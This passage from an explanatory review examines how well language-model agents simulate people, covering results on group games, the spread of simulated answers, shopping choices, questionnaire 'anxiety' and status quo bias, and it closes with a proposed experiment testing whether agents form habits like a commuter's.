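Wang and colleagues tested their simulated people in a public goods game where a leader contributes first. Across six versions of the game, the average contributions of simulated followers correlated at 0.915 with those of followers in an experiment with 120 people. The simulated followers reacted more strongly than people to how much the leader gave, and less to whether the leader had a choice. Wang and colleagues also report that the simulated followers' responses varied 20 to 300 times less than people's.

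A simulated town of nearly identical agents can be unrealistic even if its average agent is realistic. For example, if all the drivers switch to a new road on the same morning, they will jam it. Basing agents on real people with different backgrounds helps. In Park and colleagues' surveys, simulated answers had 70% of the spread of people's answers when the model knew only demographic details, and 87% when it also had interviews and surveys. Assigning personalities may help less. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) trained two small models on posts and dialogues labelled by personality type. The trained models were no better at playing different personalities than the same models without that training, though the programs that judged the dialogues often disagreed.

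Matching one person's particular choices is harder still. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant, then gave each person's description to an agent that repeated the tasks. The agents predicted well whether a person would buy anything (scoring 0.9 out of 1 on a measure that combines two kinds of error), but only about 2% picked the same product. Many products are similar, so the same shopper might also choose differently on a second visit, and the 2% should be compared with how often people repeat their own choices. Even so, 2% is too low to use such agents to forecast which product a given customer will buy.

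### Imitating a description

Even if a model's answers matched people's perfectly, the match wouldn't show how the model produced them. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an experiment in which GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and less anxious after a relaxation text. The model may have had something like anxiety, or it may have written what its training text suggests a person would answer. To test whether the result was evidence for one explanation over the other, Schulz and Scheuber asked models from three other developers to predict how a person would score. All three predicted the rise and the fall, including their approximate size, so the original result fits both explanations. Schulz and Scheuber also checked 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms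 or induced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out the second explanation.

The same doubt applies to the most relevant success, on people's preference for leaving things as they are. Pilli and Nallur had 1,100 people talk to a chatbot and then make a decision, such as which of two colleges to work for. People were more likely to choose a college if the chatbot said they already worked there, and agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 reproduced this bias. But the decisions came from a well-known study of the bias, and one option began with the words "Remain at". A model could learn from text alone that people tend to keep what they have. Also, neither the people nor the agents had repeated any action before deciding.

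Text about people may also contain people's mistakes about one another. In experiments by Gershman's team, observers seldom expected a commuter to keep taking an old route out of habit. A language model trained on text by such observers might rarely predict this habit either.

### Has anyone tested them for habit?

No published study appears to have tested whether language-model agents that simulate people keep doing something after circumstances change, as people do out of habit. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* notes that even in people, researchers have mostly studied habits in constrained tasks and know less about how everyday surroundings trigger them.

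Agents that do office and software tasks don't seem to form habits by default. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) found that, on repeated tasks, such agents used 95% to 97% of the text they generated to work out plans they already had, and often reached a different result. When the researchers added a mechanism that stores a procedure and reuses it for similar requests, the agents became consistent and cheaper to run, but they used a stored procedure where it didn't apply in 2.6% of ordinary requests and 26% of those close to the boundary. Like a driver who turns off at the old junction, the agents didn't detect these mistakes because they had skipped the reasoning that might have revealed them.

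Schulz and Scheuber describe how researchers could adapt the outcome devaluation test to agents. A version for the commuter might use two copies of the same agent. One drives the old road on 10 mornings and the other on 200, with the same travel times, and neither agent's memory contains words such as "habit" or "usual". Then both read that the bridge has opened. A planner would switch in both cases, but an agent that forms habits should be more likely to stay on the old road after 200 drives than after 10.

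The test would need a third copy that has never driven but is given one sentence saying it has taken the old road 200 times. In most current designs, driving adds lines to the agent's memory but doesn't change the language model. If the third copy stayed on the old road as often as the copy with 200 drives, a description of repetition would be enough to produce the behaviour, and the experiment would show only that the model can reproduce the usual pattern of stories about commuters.
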